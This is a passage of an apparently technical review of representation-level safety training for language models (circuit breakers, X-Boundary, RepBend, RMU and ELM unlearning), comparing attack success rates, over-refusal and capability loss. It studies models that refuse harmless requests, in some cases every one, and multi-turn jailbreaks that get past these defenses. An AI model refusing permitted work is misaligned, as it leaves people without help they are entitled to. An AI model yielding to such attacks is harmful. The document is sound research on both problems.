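Training on a model's outputs can also cause over-refusal. On PHTest, all three models refused more after supervised fine-tuning than after circuit breakers, and Qwen refused 85.3% of prompts after gradient ascent. Any training that teaches a model to resist harmful requests has to separate them from harmless ones, and it can misplace that boundary whether it computes its loss from outputs or from representations.

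The two representation-level methods also cost little general capability. Each cell gives the scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, in percent.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3 / 79.1 / 59.2 | 74.3 / 80.7 / 81.7 | 60.0 / 45.3 / 34.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.2 / 76.2 / 54.3 | 74.3 / 76.4 / 77.4 | 58.9 / 41.6 / 27.4 |
| DPO | 68.0 / 75.6 / 58.5 | 73.6 / 81.0 / 80.5 | 58.8 / 43.2 / 34.8 |
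| Gradient ascent | 68.3 / 77.9 / 62.2 | 74.6 / 80.4 / 79.3 | 60.1 / 45.6 / 34.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 67.7 / 78.5 / 59.8 | 74.2 / 80.4 / 81.1 | 59.9 / 46.6 / 33.5 |
| X-Boundary | 67.9 / 78.7 / 59.8 | 74.2 / 80.5 / 81.1 | 59.8 / 45.3 / 36.6 |

The HumanEval scores provide some of the missing evidence on coding. Circuit breakers changed them by about a point at most, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 7 points. HumanEval tasks are short, so this doesn't rule out damage to the models' ability to write longer programs.

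X-Boundary also worked on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The model trained with X-Boundary refused 8.3% of PHTest prompts, compared with 64.3% for the one trained with circuit breakers, which had a similar level of safety. The original model refused 4.0%.

Lu and colleagues also tested two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On the Llama-based one, X-Boundary cut ActorAttack's success rate from 83.5% to 34.0%, while circuit breakers cut it only to 77.5%. X-Boundary left the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, unchanged at 50%, although the average solution shrank from about 15,700 tokens to 13,300. The over-refusal results need checking because the paper gives the same four rates for X-Boundary on both reasoning models, which looks like a copying error.

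### Problems with the comparison

Lu and colleagues trained all the competing models themselves, and a retrained model can differ a good deal from the released one. Wertheizer and colleagues found that the released circuit breaker version of Llama-3 scored 7.20 on MT-Bench, above the original model's 6.44. When they retrained it with the official recipe, their version scored 0.18 below the original, and they didn't investigate why.

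X-Boundary also received some tuning that circuit breakers did not. Lu and colleagues used a validation set to choose the number of boundary-safe examples for each model, settling on 500 for Llama-3, 200 for Mistral and 100 for Qwen2.5-7B. For circuit breakers, they mostly followed the published settings.

ActorAttack's low success rates are partly due to the model being trained on multi-turn conversations from that attack. RedQueen and Crescendo are better tests of whether the protection generalises, and their success rates also fell sharply.

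The overlap between training prompts and test prompts matters more for over-refusal. OR-Bench is used here for both training and testing, as XSTest was for circuit breakers and ReFAT. Lu and colleagues removed the test prompts from the training data, but the same automatic process wrote both sets. Their ablations, mostly in the appendix, show how much this overlap matters.

### What the separation loss adds

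The ablations add one component at a time to the circuit breaker method. The table shows refusal rates in percent, with OR-Bench before the slash and the average over XSTest, OKTest and PHTest after it.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.0 / 9.8 | 1.7 / 10.3 | 4.3 / 14.7 |
| Circuit breakers, single-turn data | 14.3 / 18.0 | 6.7 / 14.3 | 18.0 / 26.6 |
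| + multi-turn harmful data | 36.0 / 34.4 | 34.0 / 30.0 | 55.0 / 42.5 |
| + boundary-safe data | 11.7 / 22.4 | 6.3 / 23.8 | 12.7 / 33.3 |
| + separation loss | 8.0 / 17.0 | 5.3 / 14.0 | 10.3 / 23.0 |

On OR-Bench, almost all of the improvement comes from adding the boundary-safe examples to the retain set, which a developer could also do with ordinary circuit breakers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the shared source leaves the separation loss little room to improve this score.

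The separation loss matters more on the other three tests. It lowered the average refusal rate by 5 points on Llama-3 and by about 10 on Qwen and Mistral, where it reduced refusals more than the boundary-safe data did. The separation loss therefore seems to help even when the test prompts don't closely resemble the training prompts.

Much of the over-refusal came from the multi-turn harmful data. Adding those conversations reduced ActorAttack's success rate on Llama-3 from 36.5% to 16.5% but doubled the refusal rate on PHTest from 26% to 52%. The geometric account makes this plausible, because the early turns of a multi-turn attack are often innocent questions. For example, a conversation that ends in a request for a poison may begin with a question about safety regulations for mercury. Training that disrupts the whole conversation could easily disrupt ordinary questions about mercury too.

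More boundary-safe data can't always replace the separation loss. Lu and colleagues report that, without the loss, 500 such examples cancelled nearly all of the safety gain. This can't be true of every model, because they chose 500 examples for Llama-3, and the version without the loss still held ActorAttack's success rate to 15.0%. Mistral is a clearer example, since the boundary-safe data raised RedQueen's success rate from 11.5% to 30.0% and the separation loss brought it down to 13.5%.

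### Does closeness cause the refusals?

Lu and colleagues support their explanation mainly with plots. They plotted representations from layer 10 of Llama-3 in two dimensions using t-SNE, a technique that keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances. Boundary-safe and harmful examples were mixed in the plots for the older methods, while X-Boundary separated them into distinct clusters.

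Such a plot is weak evidence about why a model refuses harmless requests. Two groups can overlap on a page and still be easy to separate in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Even if they are close in that space at layer 10, their closeness may not affect how later layers produce a refusal.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, looked at the full representations instead. They trained simple classifiers at each layer to tell malicious requests from ordinary instructions. The classifiers separated these two groups well but labelled most OR-Bench prompts as malicious.

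However, the ordinary instructions came from a general collection, and Zhang and colleagues had removed any that might provoke a refusal. The classifiers could therefore have learned to detect dangerous subjects rather than harmful intentions. If so, they would flag the question about meth even if the model's representations distinguished it from a harmful request. Adding some boundary-safe prompts to the harmless training group would show whether the representations contain the information needed to tell such prompts from harmful ones.

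Changing a representation and seeing what the model does is more informative. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), researchers calculated the average difference between the representations of harmful and harmless instructions at one layer, then added it to the representations of harmless instructions that the model had accepted. At the most effective layer, the model then refused 94% of them. So moving a harmless request's representation toward those of harmful requests can cause a refusal, as the geometric account predicts.

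Other interventions suggest that the account is incomplete. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing the direction associated with refusing harmful requests cut correct refusals from 65% to 20%, but suppressed mistaken refusals only about two thirds as strongly. Mistaken refusals seem to depend on regions that vary with the user's task. If so, separating one harmful cluster from one boundary-safe cluster may help with only some kinds of request.

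*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a further reason to distrust cluster plots. It tested whether a model would comply with a harmful request after the harmful component of the prompt's representation was replaced with a benign one. The replacement did not work best at the layers where harmful and benign prompts separated most clearly. At those layers, Gemma complied with only 22% of the requests and Llama with 16%.

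I think closeness to harmful requests probably causes a good part of over-refusal, but none of these interventions used a model with circuit breakers. A more direct test would measure how close each OR-Bench prompt is to the harmful set in the original model. If closeness is the cause, circuit breaker training should make the model refuse the closest prompts first.

### Weakening the erase loss near the boundary

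Zhang and colleagues propose a different remedy. X-Boundary pushes refusals away from boundary-safe prompts, while their method puts less effort into erasing the harmful examples closest to such prompts. They average the representations of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts and calculate each harmful example's cosine similarity $s_i$ to that average. Within a batch, the example's erase loss then gets the weight

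$$w_i = \frac{e^{-s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. Suppose a batch contains four harmful examples with similarities between 0.9 and 0.5.

| Similarity to OR-Bench average | Weight, τ = 0.1 | Weight, τ = 1 | Weight, τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

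Zhang and colleagues got the best balance with τ = 1 on Llama-3 and τ = 4 on Mistral. At τ = 4 the weights are almost equal, so the method hardly distinguishes between examples. But the weights add up to 1, whereas in the unweighted loss each example has a weight of 1. If their code follows the published formula, weighting a batch of four cuts the erase loss to about a quarter of its unweighted strength relative to the retain loss.

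The gain on Mistral may thus come mainly from gentler training. At τ = 4, refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset fell from 50.0% to 30.4%, but the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 11.3% to 26.3%, which is the usual tradeoff. This explanation fits Llama-3 less well, because the same temperature lowered both its HarmBench rate, from 11.7% to 2.9%, and its refusals, from 74.7% to 70.4%. A run with equal weights and a quarter of the original erase loss would help separate the two effects.

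The second part of the method changes the refusals in the retain set by inserting the first few words of a harmful answer between the harmful request and the refusal. Zhang and colleagues want the model to base its refusal on more than the request alone, since a boundary-safe request can look much like a harmful one until someone begins to answer it. A prefix of 10 tokens worked best. With 30 tokens, Mistral complied with 46.7% of HarmBench requests, presumably because it had learned to start harmful answers without reliably stopping.

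The next table compares the complete method with retrained versions of circuit breakers and X-Boundary. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs, with standard deviations of at most 2.3 points.

| Model and training | Attack success | PHTest | OR-Bench Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B**, original | 13.7 | 11.3 | 65.2 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 7.5 | 14.7 | 74.2 | 46.7 |
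| X-Boundary | 11.3 | 16.9 | 64.6 | 44.0 |
| Weighting and prefixes | 8.6 | 12.3 | 39.0 | 24.8 |
| **Mistral-7B**, original | 46.1 | 4.3 | 14.5 | 21.7 |
| Circuit breakers | 9.3 | 19.8 | 52.4 | 40.2 |
| X-Boundary | 11.0 | 13.1 | 37.5 | 31.5 |
| Weighting and prefixes | 12.2 | 6.8 | 27.9 | 28.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, original | 18.1 | 3.2 | 18.8 | 23.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 16.9 | 3.8 | 19.0 | 23.9 |
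| X-Boundary | 17.1 | 3.5 | 18.4 | 23.1 |
| Weighting and prefixes | 17.1 | 3.7 | 17.9 | 22.9 |

The trained Llama-3 model resisted attacks better than the original and refused far fewer harmless requests on two of the three tests. Safety training therefore doesn't have to increase over-refusal, at least when the original model is already too cautious. The Mistral model trained with this method refused fewer harmless requests than the one trained with circuit breakers on every test, but attacks on it succeeded slightly more often.

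The three runs make chance a less likely explanation, but it's unclear whether the models were retrained for each run or only retested. The original models' results also have nonzero standard deviations, which can only come from repeated testing. If the other models were also only retested, retraining could change their results by more than the standard deviations suggest.

None of the three methods had much effect on Qwen. Lu and colleagues had used circuit breakers to cut ActorAttack's success rate on a Qwen2.5-7B chat model from 76.0% to 15.5%, so the model can clearly learn from this kind of training. Zhang and colleagues' settings were probably too weak for it, so the low refusal rates on Qwen are not evidence in favour of any method.

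The training mostly preserved general capability. Zhang and colleagues report a decline of no more than 1.5%, but Mistral's HellaSwag score fell 2.4 points, from 83.7% to 81.3%. The 2024 circuit breaker results show a similar loss on that benchmark.

### How X-Boundary fared in other tests

The same table includes an outside test of X-Boundary, which shows a smaller advantage than the original paper reported. On Mistral, X-Boundary led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts than circuit breakers on all three tests, but attacks succeeded 1.7 points more often. On Llama-3, its refusal rate was about 10 points lower on OR-Bench Hard but slightly higher on PHTest, and it lost more than half of the safety gain. Some of the improvement on Llama-3 may therefore come from weaker training.

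Zhang and colleagues used different training data and mainly single-turn attacks, so this isn't an exact replication. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, supports the claim about safety: X-Boundary reduced the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 62.1% to 18.1%. Running the over-refusal tests on the same X-Boundary model would show whether it keeps the low refusal rates that Lu and colleagues reported.

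## What does the model write when the intervention is triggered?

The circuit breaker loss rewards any representation perpendicular to the original, whether the model then writes a polite refusal or gibberish. Developers usually want a polite refusal to a harmful request, but the loss doesn't favor one. Zou and colleagues mention directing harmful representations toward something more meaningful, such as refusals or the token that ends an answer, but they leave this to future work.

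A toy output layer shows why the model doesn't refuse by default. The layer scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of the representation and that word's vector, and the model writes the word with the highest score. Suppose the representation of a harmful text starts at (3, 4) and the model has a vocabulary of only four words.

| Next word | Its vector | Score at (3, 4) | Score at (4, −3) | Score at (−4, 3) |
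|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heat", the next step of a recipe | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| "sorry" | (−0.6, −0.8) | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| "the" | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| "purple" | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | −5 | 5 |

Both rotated vectors bring the circuit breaker loss to zero, and the model stops writing the recipe. Its next word is "the" with one vector and "purple" with the other, so neither vector makes it write "sorry".

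### Inside the disrupted model

Zou and colleagues forced models to begin an answer with the opening words of a drug recipe and compared their representations with and without circuit breakers. On Llama-3, the cosine similarity between the two sets of representations began to change sharply at layer 10, the first layer that the training targets. This happened while the model was still processing the forced opening. The representation vectors often became much longer too.

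Disruption can also start later, as when the researchers disguised the drug's name with hyphens and Mistral's representations changed only after it had begun writing. The cosine similarity fell slightly, while the vectors in later layers grew much larger. Zou and colleagues say that under attack, the model commonly starts on harmful content, then "switches to meaningless outputs" before giving any useful information. They show only a few prompts, so it's unclear how often each pattern occurs.

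The longer vectors may explain why later layers fail to restore a sensible sentence. Each layer normalises its input, computes a contribution and adds it to the running vector. A perpendicular contribution of length 5 turns a running vector of length 5 by 45 degrees, but turns one of length 50 by less than 6 degrees.

### What a user receives

If the request itself triggers the disruption, the user may get nonsense from the first word. If something in the answer triggers it, the reply starts coherently and then becomes nonsense. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes a reply from the released circuit breaker version of Llama-3 to a request about a nerve agent. It begins like a refusal, "Please note that I'll not the production of the", and soon becomes "The the."

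Gibberish does no harm as a reply to a harmful request, but users with harmless requests can get it too, as Mistral's replies on XSTest showed. An explained refusal at least lets them rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Gibberish looks like a technical fault, so they may just try again. A partial answer can be worse. For example, a parent who asks about a child's medicine might get the dose but not the maximum number of doses per day.

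Zou and colleagues suggest that a probe could detect when circuit breakers activate, stop the model and display a message that the request is considered harmful. The parent still wouldn't get an answer, but would know why.

### RepBend

*RepBend*, the method that Yousefpour and colleagues propose, tries to build the refusal into the training. Its loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{safe}})-h_0(x_{\text{safe}})\rVert_2-\alpha\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{unsafe}})-h_0(x_{\text{unsafe}})\rVert_2-\beta\,\overline{\cos}(A)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\Vert\,P_\theta)$$

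Here $P_0$ and $P_\theta$ are the output probabilities of the original model and the model under training, and $\overline{\cos}(A)$ is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of representations in the set $A$.

| Term | Data | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | harmless conversations, and refusals of harmful requests | keeps representations in place |
| Unsafe distance | harmful requests with harmful answers | pushes representations away from the originals |
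| Cosine | harmful requests with either kind of answer (the set $A$) | makes representations point the same way |
| KL | same as the first term | keeps output probabilities close to the original model's |

The cosine term is meant to pull unsafe cases toward one refusal-like direction, although its formula doesn't specify which one. The first term holds the refusals in place, so harmful answers can most easily align with them by moving toward them.

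RepBend's unsafe distance term works against this. The circuit breaker loss stops falling once the representation is at a right angle to the original, but RepBend's term keeps falling as the representation moves farther away. With the published α of 0.5, moving a text's representation from (3, 4) to (4, −3) lowers the loss by 3.5, and moving it to (40, −30) lowers it by 25. The cosine term has a weight of only 0.1, so it can't raise or lower the loss by more than 0.1.

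Removing the cosine term made Llama-3 much less safe, and a small weight on the term worked about as well as a larger one. The experiment measured successful attacks rather than garbled answers, so it doesn't show whether the term makes refusals more coherent.

The KL term acts on the model's words by measuring the divergence $\sum p\ln(p/q)$ between the original model's word probabilities $p$ and the trained model's probabilities $q$. For example, the original model might begin its answer to a harmless question with "Yes" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time. If training makes the two equally likely, the divergence is 0.19, and if it swaps them, the divergence is 0.83. The term can therefore penalise new refusals even when the representations have barely changed. Llama-3 did worse on XSTest without the term, but giving it too much weight let more harmful requests succeed.

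Yousefpour and colleagues trained RepBend, RMU and circuit breakers on the same data and also tested the released circuit breaker models. The attack success rate is an average over eight attacks. Capability is an average over eight benchmarks, with MT-Bench scores multiplied by ten.

| Model and training | Attack success, % | XSTest score, % | Compliance on harmless WildJailbreak prompts, % | Capability |
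|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-7B**, original | 60.6 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 59.2 |
| RMU | 16.2 | 78.4 | 90.4 | 47.3 |
| Circuit breakers, retrained | 19.2 | 86.9 | 97.6 | 59.0 |
| Circuit breakers, released | 11.7 | 86.2 | 82.0 | 58.9 |
| RepBend | 3.2 | 84.9 | 93.6 | 57.7 |
| **Llama-3-8B**, original | 34.0 | 85.1 | 92.0 | 67.1 |
| RMU | 10.8 | 76.9 | 72.4 | 54.8 |
| Circuit breakers, retrained | 8.6 | 84.4 | 89.2 | 66.6 |
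| Circuit breakers, released | 8.0 | 85.8 | 52.4 | 66.5 |
| RepBend | 3.1 | 84.1 | 89.2 | 65.9 |

RepBend had the lowest average attack success rate on both models, but it lowered capability by 1.2 to 1.5 points. On Llama-3, most of its lead over retrained circuit breakers comes from one attack that optimises the vectors entering the first layer. That attack succeeded 41.7% of the time against circuit breakers and 3.3% against RepBend. The average rates across the other seven attacks were 3.8% and 3.1%. On Mistral, the lead holds up better without that attack, with average rates of 14.0% for circuit breakers and 3.4% for RepBend.

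RMU looks much worse here than in most other tests. It lowered capability by about 12 points on each model, and Llama-3's MT-Bench score fell from 7.84 to 4.01. This may be partly because Yousefpour and colleagues set the retain weight to 3, compared with the 1,200 used for Zephyr elsewhere. They chose the settings for RepBend, their own method, through a wide search, and they say that RepBend is sometimes sensitive to its settings.

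RepBend doesn't always produce a coherent refusal either. After RepBend training, Llama-3 answered 3 of 320 harmful requests with garbled text, such as the fragment "illet" repeated many times. When the researchers forced the model to begin complying, it continued with random, low-probability tokens. Mistral produced garbled text more often, perhaps because the original model was less safe and its representations had to move farther.

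The AnchorRep comparison described earlier supports the same conclusion for harmless prompts. RepBend garbled fewer answers than circuit breakers did, but it refused more often than the original models. RepBend therefore seems to make failures more readable without removing over-refusal.

### Measuring fluency after unlearning

Unlearning methods face the same problem when someone asks about the removed subject. To measure how fluent the answers are, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, gave unlearned models questions from WMDP and let them write up to 500 tokens. They then calculated the text's perplexity with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B:

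$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, and $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of each token given those before it. A perplexity of 6 means the second model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Using a second model matters because a damaged model might assign high probability to its own nonsense.

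Gandikota and colleagues compared RMU with their own method, ELM, which gives the model a replacement answer to learn, written more like a novice and less like an expert on the targeted subject. ELM multiplies each word's original probability by the ratio of its probability in a novice's text to that in an expert's, then rescales the results to total 100%. Suppose the model has only two words to choose from, one technical and one vague, and originally gives the technical word 60%. If a novice would use the technical word 30% of the time and an expert 90%, its new target is about 7%. An extra fluency loss trains the model on whole passages written with these altered probabilities.

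The table gives perplexity, with MT-Bench scores in brackets.

| Model | Original | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 6.0 (7.3) | 24.8 (7.2) | 10.9 (7.1) |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.1 (5.6) | 4.1 (3.9) | 4.5 (4.8) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.6 (7.8) | 3.0 (7.4) | 7.4 (7.7) |

On Zephyr, RMU quadrupled perplexity on the removed subjects, while the MT-Bench score, which comes from ordinary conversations, barely moved.

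Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good text, however. On the base version of Llama-3, RMU more than halved perplexity but lowered the MT-Bench score from 5.6 to 3.9. Repetition is one possible reason. If a model repeats a 20-token phrase 25 times, and each token has a probability of 2% the first time and 95% after that, the passage's perplexity is about 1.2, far lower than that of normal prose. RMU also removed less knowledge from the two Llama models, which still answered 46% to 49% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, so it may have disrupted their text less often.

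Without ELM's fluency loss term, Zephyr's perplexity rose from 11.0 to 29.8 and the model wrote gibberish about the removed subjects. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, stayed fluent without it. But fluent text can still be useless, and a student may find it harder than gibberish to recognise as a failure. When asked how two virus families differ in ways that matter for vaccine development, the ELM version of Zephyr wrote that alphaviruses might be "alpha dominant" and that the subject sounded too dangerous.

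Gandikota and colleagues also found that both methods produced unusual vector lengths in early layers. The lengths returned to normal in the middle layers with ELM but stayed unusual through the last layer with RMU. The researchers suspect that these unusual lengths in later layers make RMU's output less fluent, which fits the arithmetic above, but they didn't test this by restoring normal lengths there.

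### The target vector can change unrelated behaviour

RMU does give harmful representations a destination, but the destination is a random vector. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, replaced it with vectors that stand for particular concepts. Their main variant adds a concept vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the original representation of each text to be forgotten:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\,\lVert h_\theta(x_f) - (h_0(x_f) + c\,\mathbf{v})\rVert_2^2$$

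They trained a simple classifier to separate representations of true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and used its weights as the truthfulness vector. They then unlearned the usual biology and cybersecurity texts, with WikiText as the retain set. A second variant removes the concept's component from the representations instead of adding to it.

Each cell gives the scores on TruthfulQA, WMDP and MMLU, in percent.

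| Training | Zephyr-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0 / 54.4 / 58.4 | 28.2 / 55.7 / 59.6 |
| Random vector added | 38.4 / 25.6 / 55.9 | 28.6 / 25.5 / 53.6 |
| Truthfulness vector added | 44.9 / 28.2 / 54.9 | 34.1 / 25.0 / 53.0 |
| Truthfulness component removed | 26.1 / 32.9 / 52.0 | 24.1 / 29.7 / 50.2 |

Adding the truthfulness vector raised the TruthfulQA score by 5.9 points on both Zephyr and Mistral, although the forget set was about biology and cybersecurity. Accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions fell to near chance with either the random or the truthfulness vector. Some of the multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions may also have been used to find the vector, but open-ended answers to held-out questions improved too, by an average of 5.3 points on Zephyr and 12.7 on Mistral.

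The same technique can cause extreme over-refusal. When Dang and colleagues used a refusal vector on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 3.8% to 100%, while a random vector raised it only to 4.8%. MMLU fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%, so the MMLU score would hardly have revealed the problem. Sending circuit breaker representations toward refusals, as has been suggested, could cause the same problem. To prevent it, the retain set would probably need harmless requests with helpful answers, which WikiText doesn't contain.

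A random vector is less likely to match a concept by accident. Dang and colleagues prove that, in $d$ dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and a given concept vector has absolute value at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-2e^{-(d-1)\epsilon^2/2}$, provided $\epsilon$ isn't too small. With 4,096 dimensions, the chance that it exceeds 0.1 is below 3 in a billion. The proof assumes all directions are equally likely, but RMU's vector has no negative entries, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it.

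Avoiding known concepts doesn't rule out side effects either. Dang and colleagues also asked Mistral to label positive reviews as positive or negative. The original model labeled 89.8% correctly. After unlearning with a random vector, it labeled 6.1% correctly and gave neither label for 93.2%. Another random-vector version, tested on negative reviews, labeled 93.9% correctly. It also had a higher MMLU score than the first version (55.9% against 51.3%), so the collapse may depend on the training settings or the particular random vector.

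## How much knowledge next to the targeted domain is lost?

RMU can erase a model's knowledge of a neighbouring subject while barely changing its average MMLU score. Li and colleagues applied it to three open chat models, with WikiText as the retain set. The table gives the scores before and after training, in percent except for MT-Bench.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
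| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The hazardous scores fell most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing, while MMLU fell by only 1 to 2 points. On Zephyr, three older unlearning methods lowered MMLU by 7 to 17 points and still left the biology score between 43.8% and 59.5%.

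### Scores in the neighbouring subjects

Li and colleagues also tested the model on the four MMLU subjects closest to the forget set. RMU preserved Zephyr's accuracy in college biology and college computer science but greatly reduced it in virology and computer security.

The numbers below come from the first version of their paper, which used CUT, RMU's predecessor. CUT pushed representations in a direction meant to turn an expert into a novice. The researchers later found that CUT worked by making the vectors longer, whatever their direction, so they switched to a random vector of the same length and reported the same performance.

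| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B, % | Yi-34B, % |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| All 57 subjects | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

After training, both models scored about the same on virology as they would have by guessing. Raw percentages understate such losses, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the answers right. The part of Yi's score above 25% fell by 91% in virology, 64% in computer security, 36% in college computer science and 10% in college biology.

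Zephyr's losses outside virology are less certain. The two computing subjects have only 100 questions each, so the standard error of a difference can be as large as 7 points. RMU may harm Yi less than CUT does, since it lowered the overall MMLU score by 2.0 points, compared with 3.9 for CUT.

### What the average conceals

If MMLU's 57 subjects are weighted equally, a 30-point drop in one subject lowers the average by about half a point. MMLU's usual average instead counts every question equally, and only 166 of about 14,000 questions are on virology. A 30-point drop in virology therefore lowers the overall score by 0.35 points, which is easy to mistake for noise.

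The same arithmetic gives a rough figure for the more distant subjects. The four subjects in the table account for about 0.5 points of Zephyr's overall drop and 0.8 points of Yi's, so the other 53 must have lost about 1 point on average in Zephyr and 3 in Yi. Some of those 53, such as high-school biology, aren't very distant, so the loss in subjects like history or law could be smaller.

A small overall drop can hide the complete loss of a small subject. Zephyr's 1.5-point drop combined the loss of virology with a slight average decline in other subjects. In a summary of the first version, Li and colleagues describe MMLU accuracy as "nearly untouched". In the published paper's abstract, they claim that RMU maintains general capabilities in areas such as biology and computer science. Both claims are reasonable for Zephyr's average and its college-level subjects, but they would mislead someone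 who wanted to study virology with the model.

### Is the lost virology damage?

Li and colleagues write that RMU "unlearns too much" because it removes introductory virology and computer security. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measures benign biological knowledge with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, but leaves out virology and medical genetics because they overlap significantly with the biology questions in WMDP. On this view, a low virology score may simply show that the training worked.

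The overlap is partly deliberate. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so Li and colleagues wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. Of the 1,520 biology questions in their first version, 345 concern viral vectors, which are also used in gene therapy. One asks which vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. They judged that wide public access to such knowledge would bring little benefit and could do harm, though students of gene therapy might well disagree.

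There is some evidence that removing the neighbouring knowledge also removes the dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr was about as accurate on these as on the public questions, both before and after RMU.

Still, overlap can account for only part of the virology loss. The trained models scored at about chance, so they lost nearly everything the test could detect. Unless every virology question they could previously answer was hazardous, some of what they lost was harmless knowledge. Virologists could label each of the 166 questions as hazardous or harmless, and researchers could then compare the losses in the two groups to measure the damage. Even GPT-4 scored only 58.2% on virology, compared with 93.9% on college biology, so the test may also contain many obscure or faulty questions.

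RMU also seems to do more than remove facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Someone who knew no biology could therefore beat all three RMU models, which scored between 30.7% and 34.0%. The training has probably disrupted the models' ability to process these questions at all, including any clues in the wording. The same may be true of virology, in which case much of the knowledge could still be in the weights. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, since it changes only three layers.

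For closed models, the developer can reduce the effect of the lost knowledge by giving approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, access to the original model, as Li and colleagues propose. This would do little for a nursing student, who is unlikely to be approved.

### Different preservation tests, different results

Testing only distant subjects can miss this damage completely. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko et al., 2025) compared RMU with a method that edits representations while the model runs. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a representation as a long list of features, most of them near zero and many interpretable. When features linked to bioweapons become active, the method clamps chosen features, meaning it sets them to a fixed negative value.

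The retention score covers four MMLU subjects: high-school history, high-school geography, human aging and college computer science. A footnote adds college biology. RMU lowered the WMDP biology score of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, from 58.6% to 31.5%, while the retention score rose from 57.1% to 58.3%. By this measure, RMU had no side effects, but the subjects tested did not include virology.

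Khoriaty and colleagues combine forgetting and retention in a single score:

$$A = R_{\text{good}}\,(1 - R_{\text{bad}})$$

Here $R_{\text{good}}$ and $R_{\text{bad}}$ are the shares of above-chance accuracy that the model keeps on the retention test and on the hazardous questions, each capped at 1, so a perfect result is 1. Applying the formula to the CUT results above shows how much the result depends on the retention test. Accuracy on WMDP biology fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on Zephyr and from 76.3% to 30.9% on Yi.

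| Retention test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| College biology | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| All of MMLU | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Virology | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Each column describes a single trained model, which looks excellent on two of the tests and useless on the third.

Testing retention on distant subjects doesn't necessarily favour the method a paper proposes. The best clamping version scored 0.82 to RMU's 0.81, although it lost 12% of the model's above-chance accuracy on the retention subjects. Khoriaty and colleagues chose the features to clamp by comparing hazardous biology with safe biology, but they trained their RMU model with only WikiText as retain data, so it may have learned to treat all biology as dangerous. A test on nearby biology might therefore have widened clamping's lead.

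Newer papers still often report averages. In its comparison with RMU, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* mentions topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity but gives one MMLU score per model.

### Retaining text from the same field

The obvious remedy is to put harmless text from the targeted field in the retain set. Li and colleagues had collected such text, including passages on databases and operating systems, and general biology papers that avoid the hazardous keywords. But they used WikiText instead because training worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget set. When the two were similar, the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to forget.

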